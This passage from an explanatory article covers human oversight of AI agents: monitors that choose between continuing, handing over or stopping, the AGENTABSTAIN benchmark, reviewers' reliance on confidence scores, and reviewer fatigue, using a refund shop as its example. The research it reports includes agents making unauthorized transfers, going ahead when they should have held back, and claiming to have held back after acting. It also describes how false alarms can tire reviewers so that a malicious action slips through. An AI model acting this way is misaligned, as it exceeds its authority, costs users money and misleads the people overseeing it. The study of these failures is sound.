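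To measure the advantage, they replayed runs on ALFWorld's household tasks up to a chosen point, then tried letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, and quitting. They trained monitors to predict different things from the same 26 features, and compared each monitor's choices with the best option in hindsight. The average value lost relative to that best option is called *regret*.

| What the monitor learned to predict | Regret |
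|---|---|
| Whether the agent will fail if it continues | 0.513 |
| The value of letting it continue | 0.451 |
| Whether a handover will succeed | 0.124 |
| The value of a handover | 0.094 |

Predicting whether the agent would fail was a poor way to choose between stopping a run and handing it to a person. When the failure score was above 0.7, handing over was the best choice in 46% of cases and stopping was best in 48%. Platt scaling cut the calibration error of one confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but its regret, a measure of how far decisions fall short of the best choice, stayed at 0.318.

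The expert in those tests was ideal. In a more realistic test on 300 new tasks, the agent could hand over to GPT-5.4.

| Policy | Runs handed over | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over when failure looks likely | 48% | 37% |
| Choose the option with the best predicted outcome | 35% | 45% |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% |

The second policy is clearly the best of the three, but the agents were small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that often failed. A success scored 1, a failure −1 and quitting 0, with small deductions for steps and handovers. The best policy scored only 0.03 more than quitting every task at the start. The gains were also small on math problems and HotpotQA, where the only help was the same model checking its own answer.

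*Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) applies the same principle to coding agents. Its monitor learns to let a flawed step pass if the agent can probably recover alone, and to pause for a person only when there is a concrete reason to expect the pause to help.

A shop can replay past refunds in a copy of its systems to see what each response would have achieved. It could also assign interventions at random during runs and compare the outcomes, as in *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026). For example, the shop might send a random half of its medium-confidence refunds to review. This requires only a record of each run, whether the shop intervened, and how the run ended, so the shop doesn't need access to the model.

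Even without such data, the shop can place its strictest check just before the payment. Waiting gives the harness more evidence about whether the agent needs help, but Lin and colleagues note that help is most useful before an irreversible action.

### How often agents act when they should hold back

An agent that knew when to stop would need fewer outside checks. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents know when to stop, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In each pair, one task is safe to carry out, and the other is the same task with a single change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail, a contradictory instruction or a failed tool. To pass a pair, the agent has to carry out the safe version and either refuse or ask a question on the altered one. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses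 at random can't score above 25%.

They tested 17 models, the newest from spring 2026. None passed 60% of the pairs.

| Model | Acted correctly on the safe version | Held back correctly on the altered version | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

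Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 have almost the same overall score but make different mistakes. A shop that mainly wants to avoid wrong payments would prefer Claude, while one that mainly wants fewer interruptions would prefer Gemini. On ambiguous requests, like the one from the customer with two pairs of shoes, the best model passed only 53.3% of pairs. Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with an average pass rate of 28%.

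Newer models aren't necessarily better at holding back. Across generations, the Claude models improved at it by 13 percentage points and the Gemini models by 22, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting and worse at holding back.

The failures on the altered tasks differ in how dangerous they are:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
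| Held back without saying so | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | 19.7% |
| Went ahead, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

Agents therefore went ahead in about 22% of the runs where they shouldn't have. In another 18% they did no direct harm but failed silently, because the user never learned that the task had stopped. The behavior in the last row is the rarest and the worst. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 showed it in about one in ten of the altered tasks that involved changing records.

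Agents often acted before looking for problems. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each made an unauthorized $500 transfer after acknowledging that the tool for verifying it was missing. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. When the problem appeared during a run, 74% of the agents' failures to hold back came after a tool result had already revealed it. The agents that reported a suspect count despite a warning made a similar mistake.

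The agents were no more careful when an action would change records. They held back correctly in 58.5% of such tasks, compared with 61.8% when the user had only asked for information. An agent that usually asks good questions may therefore still be careless about payments, so the harness has to add safeguards for actions like these.

### What reviewers do with a confidence score

A confidence score can help choose which cases people review, and reviewers can also see it while they work. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied both uses at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. An AI model and human raters judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The model was right 87.7% of the time, and the raters' majority vote was right 80.6% of the time.

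The raters were more accurate than the model on the sentences where it was least confident. On the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or less, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, a gain of about 30 correct verdicts. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff on the same data, so the gain may be slightly overstated, but a range of other cutoffs also gave higher accuracy than the model alone.

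Showing the raters the model's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on the model too much. Showing them only the search results and quotations it had found worked better and raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. But even this stopped helping as the raters gained experience, and the displays that steered them more began to do harm. For a doubtful refund, the shop should probably show the reviewer the order, the coupon and the policy before showing the $60 refund the agent proposed.

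People can sometimes learn to adjust for an overconfident score. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI's answers were right, and its confidence was their only useful clue. When the AI was overconfident, participants accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials but 19% in the last ten.

Learning was unusually easy in the experiment because participants found out immediately whether each judgment was right, and the scores separated right from wrong answers well enough for an ideal observer to reach 97% accuracy. The refund scores separate them less well, with an AUROC of 0.62, and a reviewer may hear about a mistake weeks later or never. Li and Steyvers also tested scores that were higher for wrong answers, and 44% of the participants who saw them failed to learn the pattern. Some of the agents' scores in earlier sections were reversed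 in the same way, so a shop should correct its scores before showing them to reviewers.

Explanations don't reliably help people decide when to trust an AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants felt more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but explaining its uncertainty didn't change how much they reported relying on it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI was right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, they were right only 49.8% of the time, so they must have rejected many correct answers. Adding explanations increased their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

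### What volume does to attention

People who face too many approval requests may stop reading them, so sending all 1,000 refunds to review makes sense only if the last review is about as careful as the first. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. These reports suggest that an approval screen should describe the effect of an action, although they can't show how often review prevented damage.

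Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how reviewer fatigue could affect safety. In one version, a reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 50 reviews. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%. With 125 proposed actions, sending all of them to this reviewer let 39% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 72% of them let only 22% through. Turan stresses that the result follows from the assumed fatigue, and no people took part. The simulation shows that more review can be less safe, but the best share of actions to review could be quite different for a real team.

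The shop can work out how much reviewer fatigue it can tolerate. A review is worthwhile only if the chance of an error, times the catch rate, times $50, exceeds $4. Reviewers therefore have to catch more than 40% of the errors in the 600 refunds with a 20% error rate, but just over 16% in the 100 refunds with a 50% error rate. They should start with the riskiest refunds, while they are fresh.

False alarms also let an attacker tire reviewers out. In Turan's simulation, a guard that sent 88% of harmless actions to a reviewer let a malicious action through 40% of the time when it came after 50 harmless ones. A guard that sent only 26% still stopped the malicious action after 50 harmless ones, but it also failed when many more came first.

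A decline in reviewers' attention may go unnoticed for a long time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers can become overloaded long before a failure gets past them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise, rotating them between tasks, and dropping targets that reward speed over scrutiny.

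The shop can also measure the catch rate directly by adding refunds with known errors to the queue. If reviewers catch 35 of 50, the true rate is probably between 57% and 83%, which puts the review threshold between about 0.86 and 0.90. Even a small test can therefore set the threshold fairly well, but the shop should run it both early and late in the day.

### Plotting coverage against error

A policy's total cost depends on the organization's own costs, so it is little help in comparing scoring methods elsewhere. A more general comparison uses *coverage*, the share of cases the agent handles without review, and the error rate among those cases. Moving the threshold changes both, and plotting them against each other gives a curve. Lin and colleagues recommend judging a method over the whole curve, because results at a single threshold can make it look better or worse than it is.

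For the 1,000 refunds, we can compare the agent's score with one that also takes account of coupons:

| Refunds paid without review | Errors among them, agent's score | Errors among them, score with coupons |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20.0% | 8.0% |
| 60% | 20.0% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 21.7% |
| 100% | 27.5% | 27.5% |

A score that ranked refunds at random would have an error rate of about 27.5% at every level of coverage. The agent's score does only modestly better, but using the coupon information greatly reduces errors among the refunds ranked safest. Platt scaling changes neither the curve nor the AUROC.

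In the study by Jain and colleagues, the model kept about 85% of the sentences and got about 7.6% of those wrong, compared with 12.3% of all sentences. The rest went to people, who were wrong about 29% of the time, but the curve doesn't include their errors. A team should report the reviewers' error rate alongside the curve.

The curve also weights every error equally, so a wrong $500 payment counts the same as a wrong $5 payment. A shop with refunds of very different sizes can plot the money lost to errors instead of the error rate. It should also draw a separate curve for steps it can't undo, because a policy that works well for order lookups may release too many bad payments.
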